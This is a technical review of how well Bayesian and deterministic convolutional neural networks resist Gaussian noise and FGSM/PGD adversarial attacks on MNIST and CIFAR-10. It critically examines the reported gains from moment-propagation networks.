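# Robustness of Bayesian and Deterministic Neural Networks to Gaussian Noise and Adversarial Examples

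## How a Bayesian CNN predicts, and how noise and attacks are measured

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network widely used to classify images. It applies small filters to an image in successive layers and outputs a probability for each class. Training sets its weights, the numbers that define the filters and the connections between layers. A deterministic CNN has one fixed value for each weight, so the same image always yields the same probabilities. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, and it predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from that distribution.

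Most tests of BNNs and deterministic CNNs use small public image sets: MNIST (handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels), FashionMNIST (items of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes). Both kinds of network do well on clean images but lose accuracy when the images are disturbed. The disturbance may be random, like the grain of a poor sensor, or computed deliberately to make the network err. Researchers disagree about whether BNNs withstand either kind of disturbance better than deterministic CNNs, and much of the disagreement is due to differences in how each team built and measured the disturbance.

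### One set of weights or many

Training a deterministic CNN means searching for the weights $w$ that make the labels of the training data $\mathcal{D}$ most probable. Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. With or without the penalty, training produces a single setting of the weights, even though other settings may fit the data almost as well and give different predictions for new images.

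Bayesian inference keeps them. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$, which measures how well a given setting explains the training labels:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w).$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have had their say. To classify a new image $x$, a BNN averages the class probabilities over the posterior. In practice it draws $M$ sets of weights and takes the mean:

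$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y\mid x,w_m).$$

The averaged prediction, which some papers call the Bayesian model average or the posterior predictive mean, averages the sampled networks' probabilities, not their weights. If six of ten sampled networks give the class "7" a probability of 0.9 and the other four give it 0.2, the averaged prediction for "7" is 0.62, so the disagreement lowers the confidence. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, the part of the total uncertainty that comes from not knowing the weights. The usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy (spread) of the averaged probabilities.

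Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network of useful size. Variational inference (VI) replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions $q_\theta(w)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable settings of that family. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, which is zero only when they coincide. The true posterior is unknown, but a little algebra removes it from the problem, and minimising the divergence turns out to be the same as maximising

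$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term is the expected log-likelihood, the average log-probability that weights drawn from $q_\theta$ assign to the training labels. On its own, it would push $q_\theta$ to shrink onto the best-fitting weights, which brings back the deterministic network. The second term penalizes $q_\theta$ for moving away from the prior. Without the first term, $q_\theta$ would equal the prior and nothing would be learned. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, call the two parts the likelihood cost and the complexity cost. Only the likelihood cost is summed over all training images, so with more data the fit counts for more and the distribution generally tightens.

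### Four approximations and what they cost

Bayes-by-Backprop (BBB), which Blundell and colleagues introduced, gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. At every training step it draws a standard normal number $\xi$ for each weight, sets $w = \mu + \sigma\xi$, computes the ordinary gradient by backpropagation and uses it to adjust both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Having two parameters for each weight doubles the total number, and prediction takes one pass through the network per sample of the weights. The approximation is crude because independent Gaussians ignore all correlation between weights and have a single peak, whereas the true posterior has many. Some papers call the same method parameter-space variational inference, or PSVI.

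Monte Carlo dropout requires even fewer resources. Dropout is a training technique, originally meant to prevent overfitting, that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that this training fits an approximate posterior in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero. The underlying model is a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The user leaves dropout on at test time, runs the image through the network $T$ times and averages the outputs. The method adds no parameters, the $T$ passes can run in parallel, and any network already trained with dropout can be used. Researchers dispute whether the method is Bayesian. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists objections to the Bayesian interpretation, a strong sensitivity to the dropout settings, and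 poor agreement with true posteriors in other researchers' comparisons. Robustness results from Monte Carlo dropout alone are therefore weak evidence about Bayesian networks in general.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) aims to sample from the posterior itself. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior density and records its position at intervals. If the simulation runs for long enough, these positions are samples from the exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They used 512 specialised processors to run HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, and they do not propose it for practical use. Even with that much computation, their chains did not explore every direction in weight space, though about 91%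 of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence check.

HMC is useful as a reference despite the computation it requires, because if an HMC network fails a test, a crude approximation of the posterior is unlikely to be the reason. Izmailov and colleagues also used HMC to evaluate methods that need less computation. They found that a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several ordinary networks trained separately, matched HMC's predictions more closely than standard VI did. "Bayesian" in the title of a robustness paper can therefore refer to quite different methods, some of them further from the true posterior than an ensemble of deterministic CNNs.

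Very different weights can compute nearly the same function, so the fourth method, function-space variational inference (FSVI), applies the variational idea to the functions that the weights produce. It has to compare those functions on a limited selection of inputs, which is a further approximation and adds work to each training step. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, describe FSVI as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates in computer vision. They test all four methods on MNIST and FashionMNIST but leave out HMC on CIFAR-10; they say HMC is practical only up to a few hundred thousand parameters.

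### Random noise and computed attacks

Gaussian noise is the simpler disturbance to define. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the tester adds an independent random number to each pixel:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + n_i, \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\sigma^2$ the variance. Papers report either one. A variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a reader who confuses the two would misjudge the noise by a factor of about three. The noise does not depend on the model under test, so the same noisy images can be used to test any number of networks.

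Unlike Gaussian noise, an attack is computed for a particular model. An adversarial example is an input changed within a small limit to make the model err. In nearly all the work on this question, the limit is a radius $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change $\eta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class.

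The usual radii are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The last is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, or about 0.03. The MNIST radius can be ten times larger because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read a digit after a change that would ruin a photograph. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that no classifier could withstand a radius above 0.5, because an attacker could then turn every image the same uniform grey.

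The oldest of the standard attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full radius in that direction, in a single step. This is the best possible attack if the loss is linear in the pixel values, and also for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. In a deep network the loss is curved, so one long step can miss the change that raises it most.

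Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It starts from a random point within the radius and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 their hardest version took 20 steps of 2/255. To see whether PGD was missing anything, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD finds about the worst that a gradient-based attack can find. It holds only as long as the gradients carry information, though. When they vanish or mislead, a condition known as gradient masking, the attack fails although adversarial examples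 exist.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. For a BNN, the predicted class is the one with the largest averaged probability. Any measured value is an upper bound, since a better attack at the same radius can only lower it. Under FGSM at radius 0.3, the accuracy of the standard MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% to 6.4%, while a standard four-layer CNN tested by Feng and colleagues kept about 37%. Under PGD, the four-layer CNN kept only 1.1%. Neither network was Bayesian, so differences of thirty points under FGSM can arise between ordinary CNNs and mean very little.

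The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the number of steps. A white-box attack is one computed with full access to the model under test. For a BNN this includes the ability to draw weights from its posterior. A transfer attack is one computed on some other model and then applied to the target, in the hope that both make the same mistakes. Mądry and colleagues ran both on one CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images), each time with seven steps of PGD at 8/255:

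| Where the attack was computed | Accuracy of the hardened network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| On the network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| On a separately trained hardened copy (transfer) | 64.2% |
| On a copy trained on clean images only (transfer) | 86.0% |

The last attack had almost no effect, and a tester who ran only that one would have reported that the network was nearly invulnerable. Published papers do not always label attacks in a way that shows whether they were computed on the network being tested. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) computed adversarial images on a baseline CNN and then fed the same images to several Bayesian models. They list five of the methods as white-box attacks, which is correct for the CNN, but all five were transfer attacks when used on the Bayesian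 models.

### Why noise and attacks need separate verdicts

A linear classifier is enough to show how much the effects of Gaussian noise and adversarial attacks differ. It multiplies each of $d$ pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. In this example, all the weights have the same size $w$, and some are positive and some negative.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Each pixel shifts the score by a random amount of typical size $\varepsilon w$, upwards or downwards, and most of these shifts cancel. Variances of independent numbers add, so the total shift has variance $d\,\varepsilon^2 w^2$ and a typical size of

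$$\varepsilon w\sqrt{d}.$$

An attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ lets nothing cancel. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and adds $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every pixel then contributes the full $\varepsilon w$ in the same direction, and the shift is

$$\varepsilon w d.$$

The attack is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 28 for MNIST ($d = 784$) and about 55 for CIFAR-10 ($d = 3{,}072$, with three colour values per pixel).

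For example, on MNIST let $w = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and suppose that an image lies on the correct side by a score of 1. The noise typically moves the score by 0.084, so only a shift of about twelve standard deviations would change the class. The attack moves the score by 2.35, and a radius of about 0.13 would have been enough. The attack has a larger effect because of its direction. The noise and the attack change the image by about the same Euclidean distance, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, and the noise changes roughly a third of the pixels by more than the attacker is allowed.

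The ratio of $\sqrt{d}$ assumes equal weights. In general, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is $\sqrt{d}$ when all the absolute weights are equal and 1 when only a single pixel matters. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) analyse this dependence in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* and show that the ratio is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ for weights pointing in a random direction. That still makes the attack about 22 times stronger on MNIST and 44 times on CIFAR-10.

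Deep networks are not linear, so the figures for linear models should not be applied to them directly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ still holds for disturbances measured by Euclidean length if the boundary between classes curves only slightly, and their measurements on deep networks agreed well with the theory. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks behave much less linearly along the FGSM direction than along random ones, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed when they explained adversarial examples by linearity. There is little doubt that the gap is large, but its size in a given CNN has to be measured by experiment.

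Fawzi and colleagues also studied the intermediate case, in which an attacker can search only a random subset of directions. With one percent of the dimensions to choose from, the attacker needs a disturbance about ten times the minimum, whatever the size of the image. An attack is similarly limited when its gradients are uninformative. If the gradient signs that PGD follows are random, the shift in the linear example drops to $\varepsilon w\sqrt{d}$, the same as for noise, and if the gradients are exactly zero, the steps do not move the image at all. In both cases the model will look robust because the attack can do no more harm than noise.

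Training on noise gives the most direct evidence that resistance to random noise does not bring resistance to adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with random changes of up to 0.25 in each pixel, then attacked them with FGSM at the same radius. The training gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

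A fair comparison of the two kinds of network also requires equal accuracy on clean images, since a model that starts at 99% and one that starts at 95% can end at the same accuracy after losing quite different amounts. This condition is easy to meet. On MNIST, the four-layer Bayesian CNNs of Feng and colleagues scored between 99.2% and 99.4% on clean images, depending on the inference method, and their deterministic CNN scored 99.3%. The comparison can then test whether the Bayesian model loses less accuracy than the deterministic one, and the answer may differ between noise and attacks.

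## Carrying uncertainty through the layers: the reported gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Some of the widest reported gaps in robustness between Bayesian and deterministic CNNs, under both noise and adversarial attacks, come from overlapping teams of researchers at Rowan University. Their networks use moment propagation, in which each layer computes the mean and covariance of its outputs from those of its inputs. The covariance is a matrix with the variance of each value on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, a measure of how much each pair of values varies together. One pass through the network gives both a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty, without drawing many sets of weights and averaging the outputs.

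The team has published three versions of the idea. *Extended Variational Inference for Propagating Uncertainty in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dera, Rasool and Bouaynaya, 2019) introduced the first, eVI. *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Carannante, Dera and colleagues, 2020) introduced ensemble density propagation (EnDP). *PremiUm-CNN* (Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2021) extended eVI to deeper networks under the name exVDP and added a more accurate variant, unVDP. The versions differ mainly in how they handle the activation function.

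### From pixels to class probabilities

A convolutional layer multiplies every small patch of the image by the same filter. Let the rows of a matrix $\tilde{X}$ hold the patches, and let the weights of one filter have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The outputs $z$ then have

$$\mu_z = \tilde{X}m, \qquad \Sigma_z = \tilde{X}\,\Sigma\,\tilde{X}^{T}.$$

Nothing is approximate at this point, because the image is fixed and the operation is linear.

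The activation function $\psi$ bends the values, and a Gaussian that passes through it is no longer Gaussian. eVI replaces the curve with its tangent at the mean, which is a first-order Taylor approximation:

$$\mu_g \approx \psi(\mu_z), \qquad \sigma_g^2 \approx \sigma_z^2\,\psi'(\mu_z)^2.$$

unVDP uses the unscented transformation, a technique from the tracking of moving objects. It picks $2d$ points at fixed positions around the mean, where $d$ is the number of values in the feature map (the output of one filter), sends each point through $\psi$, and takes the mean and covariance of the results. On MNIST that makes 1,152 points per filter. EnDP does the same with random samples: 1,000 of them on MNIST, and twice the size of the feature map on CIFAR-10. Carannante and colleagues found that more samples improved accuracy and lengthened training.

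The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, shows the difference. For an input with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, the true output has a mean of 0.140 and a variance of 0.022. The tangent method ignores the cut at zero and gives a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04. The unscented method uses two points, 0.3 and −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0.3 and 0. Their mean is 0.15 and their variance is 0.0225, much closer to the true values.

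Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block. All three versions choose the largest *mean* and keep the corresponding rows and columns of the covariance. This is an approximation, because the largest of several uncertain values is on average larger than the largest of their means.

In the fully connected layer, both the inputs and the weights are uncertain, so the layer multiplies random quantities together. For a weight $w$ and an independent input $b$,

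$$\mathbb{E}[wb] = \mu_w\mu_b, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[wb] = \sigma_w^2\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w^2\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2\sigma_w^2.$$

Suppose that the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.04, and the input has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01. The output mean is 1.0. The variance is $0.0004 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.0504$, and most of it comes from the uncertain input, which the large weight magnifies. For whole vectors, with $m_h$ and $\Sigma_h$ the mean and covariance of the weights that lead to output $h$, and $\mu_b$ and $\Sigma_b$ those of the inputs, the formula becomes

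$$\mathrm{Var}[f_h] = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_h\Sigma_b) + m_h^{T}\Sigma_b m_h + \mu_b^{T}\Sigma_h\mu_b,$$

and two different outputs $i$ and $j$ have covariance $m_i^{T}\Sigma_b m_j$. The later convolutional layers use the same rule, because their inputs are uncertain too.

Finally, softmax turns the scores $f$ (logits) into probabilities $y$. Every version uses the tangent approximation for this step: $\mu_y \approx \mathrm{softmax}(\mu_f)$ and $\Sigma_y \approx J\Sigma_f J^{T}$, where the matrix $J = \mathrm{diag}(\mu_y) - \mu_y\mu_y^{T}$ contains the partial derivatives of softmax.

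Training then needs a loss that uses the covariance. Dera and colleagues write the correct label as a vector with a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere, and they treat it as a draw from a Gaussian with the propagated mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Apart from a constant and the usual KL penalty, the loss for one image is

$$\tfrac12\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac12\,(y-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

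Dera and colleagues hypothesise that this design makes the network robust. Each filter has a variance that measures the uncertainty of the feature it has learned. Because the variances pass through the layers, the network can rely less on uncertain features when the image is perturbed.

### The reported accuracies

All three papers use the same MNIST network: one convolutional layer with 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, a ReLU, one max-pooling layer and one fully connected layer. The team compared it with a deterministic CNN and with Bayes-by-Backprop (BBB). The table's figures for these two baselines come from the eVI paper, and all values are percentages of test images classified correctly.

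| Disturbance | Deterministic CNN | BBB | eVI | EnDP | exVDP | unVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 | 96 | 97 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.1 | 79 | 86 | 94 | 95 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.2 | 70 | 76 | 85 | 86 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.3 | 55 | 63 | 74 | – | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| FGSM, level 0.1 | 58 | 91 | 95 | 95 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| FGSM, level 0.2 | 14 | 45 | 81 | 83 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
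| FGSM, level 0.3 | 14 | 16 | 50 | – | 51.6 | 66.1 |

The propagating networks outperform the others in every row with disturbed inputs. Under FGSM at 0.2, eVI scores 67 points higher than the deterministic CNN, a gap far larger than the usual difference between ordinary CNNs.

In 2019 the team did not say whether the Gaussian "level" was a variance or a standard deviation. Carannante and colleagues call it a variance when they repeat the eVI figures, and *PremiUm-CNN* also defines it as a variance. The eVI levels are therefore almost certainly variances, with standard deviations of about 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55. The FGSM levels give the size of the change to each pixel, so rows with the same number are not comparable across the two halves of the table. Gaussian noise at level 0.1 is about as large per pixel as FGSM at 0.3. The deterministic CNN's accuracy is 79% under that noise and 14% under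 that attack, while eVI's is 94% and 50%. Even in the results most favourable to Bayesian networks, an attack does far more damage than noise of similar size.

For CIFAR-10, the team used six convolutional layers. In 2019 it compared eVI with Bayes-CNN, which applies BBB to convolutional filters, and with Monte Carlo dropout. All three networks scored 85% or 86% on clean images. Under FGSM at 5%, eVI scored 80%, Bayes-CNN 68% and dropout 52%. EnDP scored 82% under the same attack. Carannante and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise at 5%, under which EnDP scored 85%, eVI 82%, Bayes-CNN 77% and dropout 75%. Neither paper includes a deterministic CNN on CIFAR-10, so these figures don't show whether any of the Bayesian methods beats a standard network.

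*PremiUm-CNN* fills that gap. It includes an 18-layer residual network (ResNet, which has shortcuts that skip layers) in two versions, one deterministic and one with moment propagation, called VDP-ResNet. It also adds PGD with up to 40 steps. Dera and colleagues give the attack sizes as one third of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. With pixels from 0 to 1, the largest is about 0.033, slightly above the customary 8/255 (about 0.031).

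| Attack size | ResNet, FGSM | VDP-ResNet, FGSM | ResNet, PGD | VDP-ResNet, PGD | VDP-ResNet, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 82.4 | 89.2 | 75.1 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| 0.017 | 56.1 | 83.6 | 23.3 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 0.033 | 47.5 | 79.1 | 13.8 | 69.8 | 79.3 |

On clean images the ResNet scored 91.1% and VDP-ResNet 90.0%. Results were similar for a ten-layer CNN without shortcuts, where exVDP scored 69.7% and unVDP 70.5% under the largest PGD attack, compared with 42.9% for dropout. This table is the team's best evidence because it has a matched deterministic baseline, a multi-step attack, and a gap of 56 points.

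The pattern also held beyond MNIST and CIFAR-10. On radar images of farmland in Flevoland, under the strongest FGSM attack, unVDP labelled 61.8% of patches correctly, compared with 47.4% for a CNN. On brain scans, the attack reduced unVDP's overlap (1 is perfect) with the true outline of the whole tumour from 0.853 to 0.817, and a CNN's from 0.781 to 0.434.

Moment propagation requires considerable extra computation. In Dera and colleagues' timings on MNIST, exVDP took about 60 times as long as the CNN to classify one image, and unVDP took 130 times as long. They still call the method's complexity comparable to that of a deterministic network because it adds few parameters, 202 on top of 25,280 in one worked example.

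### The variance does not choose the class

The equations limit the confidence-weighting hypothesis because variances never enter the calculation of the means. In eVI and exVDP, the mean after a convolution depends only on the mean weights. The mean after the activation is $\psi$ of the mean before it. Max-pooling selects by the means, the fully connected layer multiplies means, and softmax takes the mean scores. The predicted class is therefore the same class that a deterministic CNN would predict with every weight set to its mean.

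So at test time eVI cannot discount an uncertain feature and does not average over weights. If it is more robust, training must have led it to better mean weights. This is possible because the loss contains $\log|\Sigma|$, which rewards a small output variance wherever the prediction is already good, and the term $m_h^{T}\Sigma_b m_h$ grows when the output weights rely on uncertain features. Training will therefore tend to move weight away from those features. Carannante and colleagues describe this as confidence information entering the optimisation and the network learning "robust" parameters.

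In unVDP and EnDP, the variance shifts the means at each activation, so confidence could also affect predictions at test time. But on MNIST, unVDP and exVDP stay within about two points of each other in every row except FGSM at 0.3, where unVDP leads by 14.5. On the ten-layer network, they are within a point under PGD. exVDP, whose predictions are those of an ordinary CNN, already shows most of the reported advantage.

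A richer posterior doesn't explain the gains either. *PremiUm-CNN* describes its tensor normal prior as a way to capture correlations among a filter's weights, but its training objective assumes a diagonal covariance, and the parameter count it reports allows only one variance per filter. BBB learns one variance per weight, or 25 per filter in the MNIST network, and did much worse.

The difference between eVI and the baselines therefore lies in the training objective, which changes in at least two ways. It uses a Gaussian likelihood where classifiers usually use cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the right class), and its KL term penalises large mean weights much as weight decay does. A deterministic CNN with squared-error loss and matching weight decay would show how much of the gain comes from those two changes alone, but none of the three papers includes one.

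### How strong the attacks were

Every attack in these papers is targeted, aiming to make the network classify MNIST images as "3" and CIFAR-10 images as "cat". An untargeted attack can push an image into any wrong class, usually the nearest, so it succeeds more often. About a tenth of the test images already show a 3 or a cat, and the attack pushes the network towards the right answer on those. The papers don't mention removing them. This probably explains why the deterministic CNN's accuracy on MNIST stops falling at 14%, since most of the images it still classifies correctly may be 3s.

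The MNIST attacks also use a single step, and such attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The PGD results on CIFAR-10 answer that objection only in part, because Dera and colleagues give the step size as 1 and *PremiUm-CNN* does not specify the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, each step is about thirty times too large for the allowed range, and the projection puts every pixel back at one edge or the other. The attack then jumps between extremes and cannot settle on a good point in between. If pixels run from 0 to 255, the step is equivalent to 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is sensible. Even a sensible step size may not be the best one. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) reports that the developers of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, showed that adapting the step size during the attack makes PGD markedly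 stronger than a fixed step does.

AutoAttack results also offer a comparison for the 70% accuracy that the propagating networks kept under PGD. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer residual network trained against ten-step PGD kept about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. VDP-ResNet's reported accuracy is 23 points higher, even though it saw no attacked images in training and was tested at a slightly larger radius. The attacks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But it would be remarkable for a network to beat adversarial training by that much without using it, so a weak attack is the likelier explanation.

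Dera and colleagues considered whether their networks mask gradients. They noticed that the networks' logits shrink as the attack grows stronger, and they suggested that this "logit squeezing" contributes to the robustness. They also acknowledged other researchers' finding that squeezed logits can mislead a gradient-based attacker. To check for masking, they computed attacks on a network of the same design trained without moment propagation and transferred them to their own networks. The transferred attacks did less harm than the white-box ones, and they concluded that their networks do not mask gradients.

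The conclusion is too strong. Masking is very likely if a transferred attack does more damage than the white-box attack, but the reverse result is only weak evidence against masking. Attacks computed on an undefended copy are often weak, as they were against the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues, so even a partly masked white-box attack could do more damage. The result is also borderline by the team's own criterion under FGSM at the largest perturbation size, where VDP-ResNet scored 79.1% against the white-box attack and 79.0% against the transferred one.

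exVDP makes the same predictions as a CNN with its mean weights, so anyone with the trained model could test it more directly by copying those weights into an ordinary network and attacking that network with untargeted PGD on the cross-entropy loss, or with AutoAttack. If the accuracy stayed near 70%, the gain would be real, and a deterministic network with those weights would have it too.

### The baselines

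The three papers appear to share one set of baseline runs, so they do not amount to three separate confirmations. All twelve accuracies for CNN and BBB on disturbed MNIST images match between the 2019 paper and *PremiUm-CNN* once the latter's decimals are cut off (91.5 becomes 91, and 14.7 becomes 14). EnDP also repeats the earlier numbers. However, the clean accuracy of the same two baselines rose from 96% to 97.7% and 97.8%. None of the papers reports repeated runs or error margins.

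Those baselines were also weak. *PremiUm-CNN* reports training for four epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST, with a low learning rate. The four-layer CNN of Feng and colleagues reached 99.3% on clean images, against 96% to 97.7% here, and a network with a single convolutional layer that has barely finished training may be unusually sensitive to noise. The same concern applies to the Gaussian noise results, although they are more believable than the attack results because gradient masking cannot affect them. They show that one way of training a small CNN produced weights that tolerate noise better than another way did.

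The CIFAR-10 accuracies under noise are harder to accept as they stand. The lowest noise level in *PremiUm-CNN* has a standard deviation of 0.0033 on a scale of 0 to 1, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. This barely visible noise lowered Bayes-CNN's accuracy from 92.1% to 87.0%, yet ten times as much noise lowered it only another 1.8 points. Accuracy normally falls slowly at first and then faster, so part of the initial drop may reflect some other difference between the clean and noisy tests, such as how the images were prepared. exVDP followed the expected pattern, losing 0.4 points at the lowest noise level and 2.7 at the highest.

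No one appears to have independently retested moment propagation against a modern attack. Feng and colleagues attacked networks trained with four kinds of Bayesian inference, but not with moment propagation.

### Output variance and the signal-to-noise ratio

Both papers by Dera and colleagues also plot the variance of the network's prediction against the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the image relative to that of the disturbance, in decibels (dB). In the 2019 paper, the variance of eVI's predicted class rose steadily as Gaussian noise lowered the ratio. *PremiUm-CNN* also tests adversarial attacks. On MNIST, the average variance stays near 2.4 for exVDP and 1.8 for unVDP while the disturbance is slight, and rises to 5 or more once an attack lowers the ratio to 7.5 dB. It rises faster under attacks than under Gaussian noise. Under a targeted attack, the covariances between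 the target class and all the others also increase, whereas under Gaussian noise the increases have no pattern. The team proposes using this to detect attacks.

Part of the rise follows from the first-layer formula. If all weights in a filter have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of its output is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch. MNIST images are mostly black, so this sum is zero over much of the image. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 raises the sum to about 2.5 in a patch of 25 pixels. The output variance grows because the patch is brighter, and an extra stroke would increase it in the same way.

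The variances EnDP reports are not literal variances of probabilities, because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. Carannante and colleagues show an attacked "2" that EnDP classified as a "3" with probability 0.82 and a variance of 6.8. A variance that large means the tangent approximation to softmax is no longer accurate, and the output is better treated as an uncalibrated score.

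The variance can also mislead when used as a score. Slides by Dera, Buaynaya and colleagues (2022) for a conference talk on *PremiUm-CNN* include a very noisy digit that exVDP classified correctly with a variance of 29, and an attacked digit that it assigned to the attacker's target with a variance of 1.1. A threshold between these values would have rejected the correct classification and accepted the wrong one, though the two images were hand-picked.

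### The same idea with fixed weights

*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence from a method that carries variance through a network without being Bayesian. Each weight has one fixed value, and the uncertainty is in the image. The method treats each input as the centre of a Gaussian (or of a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails) and calculates how that distribution spreads through the network. For the activation function, it uses the same tangent rule as eVI. The paper proves that, for a single ReLU, this rule gives the best possible Gaussian approximation in total variation, a measure of how much probability two distributions place differently. This lends some support to eVI's simplest step, although the unscented method does better on a different measure, closeness to the true mean and variance,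 in the example above.

With tangents at every layer, the output covariance takes a compact form:

$$\Sigma_y = J\,\Sigma_x J^{T},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the assumed input noise and $J$ now holds the slopes of the whole network, that is, the sensitivity of each output to each pixel. A loss that discourages output variance therefore discourages sensitivity to the pixels directly, which makes a gain in robustness plausible. In eVI the link is less direct, because there the variance comes from the weights.

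Petersen and colleagues trained small CNNs with a loss built on the probability that the correct class outscores each rival, and attacked them on MNIST with PGD at a radius of 16/255, about 0.063. The best version kept 85% accuracy, against 14% for a CNN trained with cross-entropy. They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and found their networks substantially more robust than conventionally trained ones. Their tests were in some ways stricter than those of the Rowan group. They ran PGD with both cross-entropy and their own training loss, and reported the lower results, which came from their own loss. To guard against gradient masking, they counted an attack as successful whenever the gradient was zero for some or all of the pixels.

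That last rule may exaggerate the gap. The team applied it in all its plots and notes that zero gradients also occur in networks trained with cross-entropy. The baseline's 14% at a radius of 0.063 is strikingly low compared with the Rowan group's CNN, which kept 58% at the larger radius of 0.1, though against a weaker attack. Some of the baseline's failures may be images on which PGD found no adversarial example. The 85% is also the best result from many settings of the assumed input noise, each with its own trained model, and the radius is about a fifth of the usual 0.3. Petersen and colleagues state that adversarial training remains more robust.

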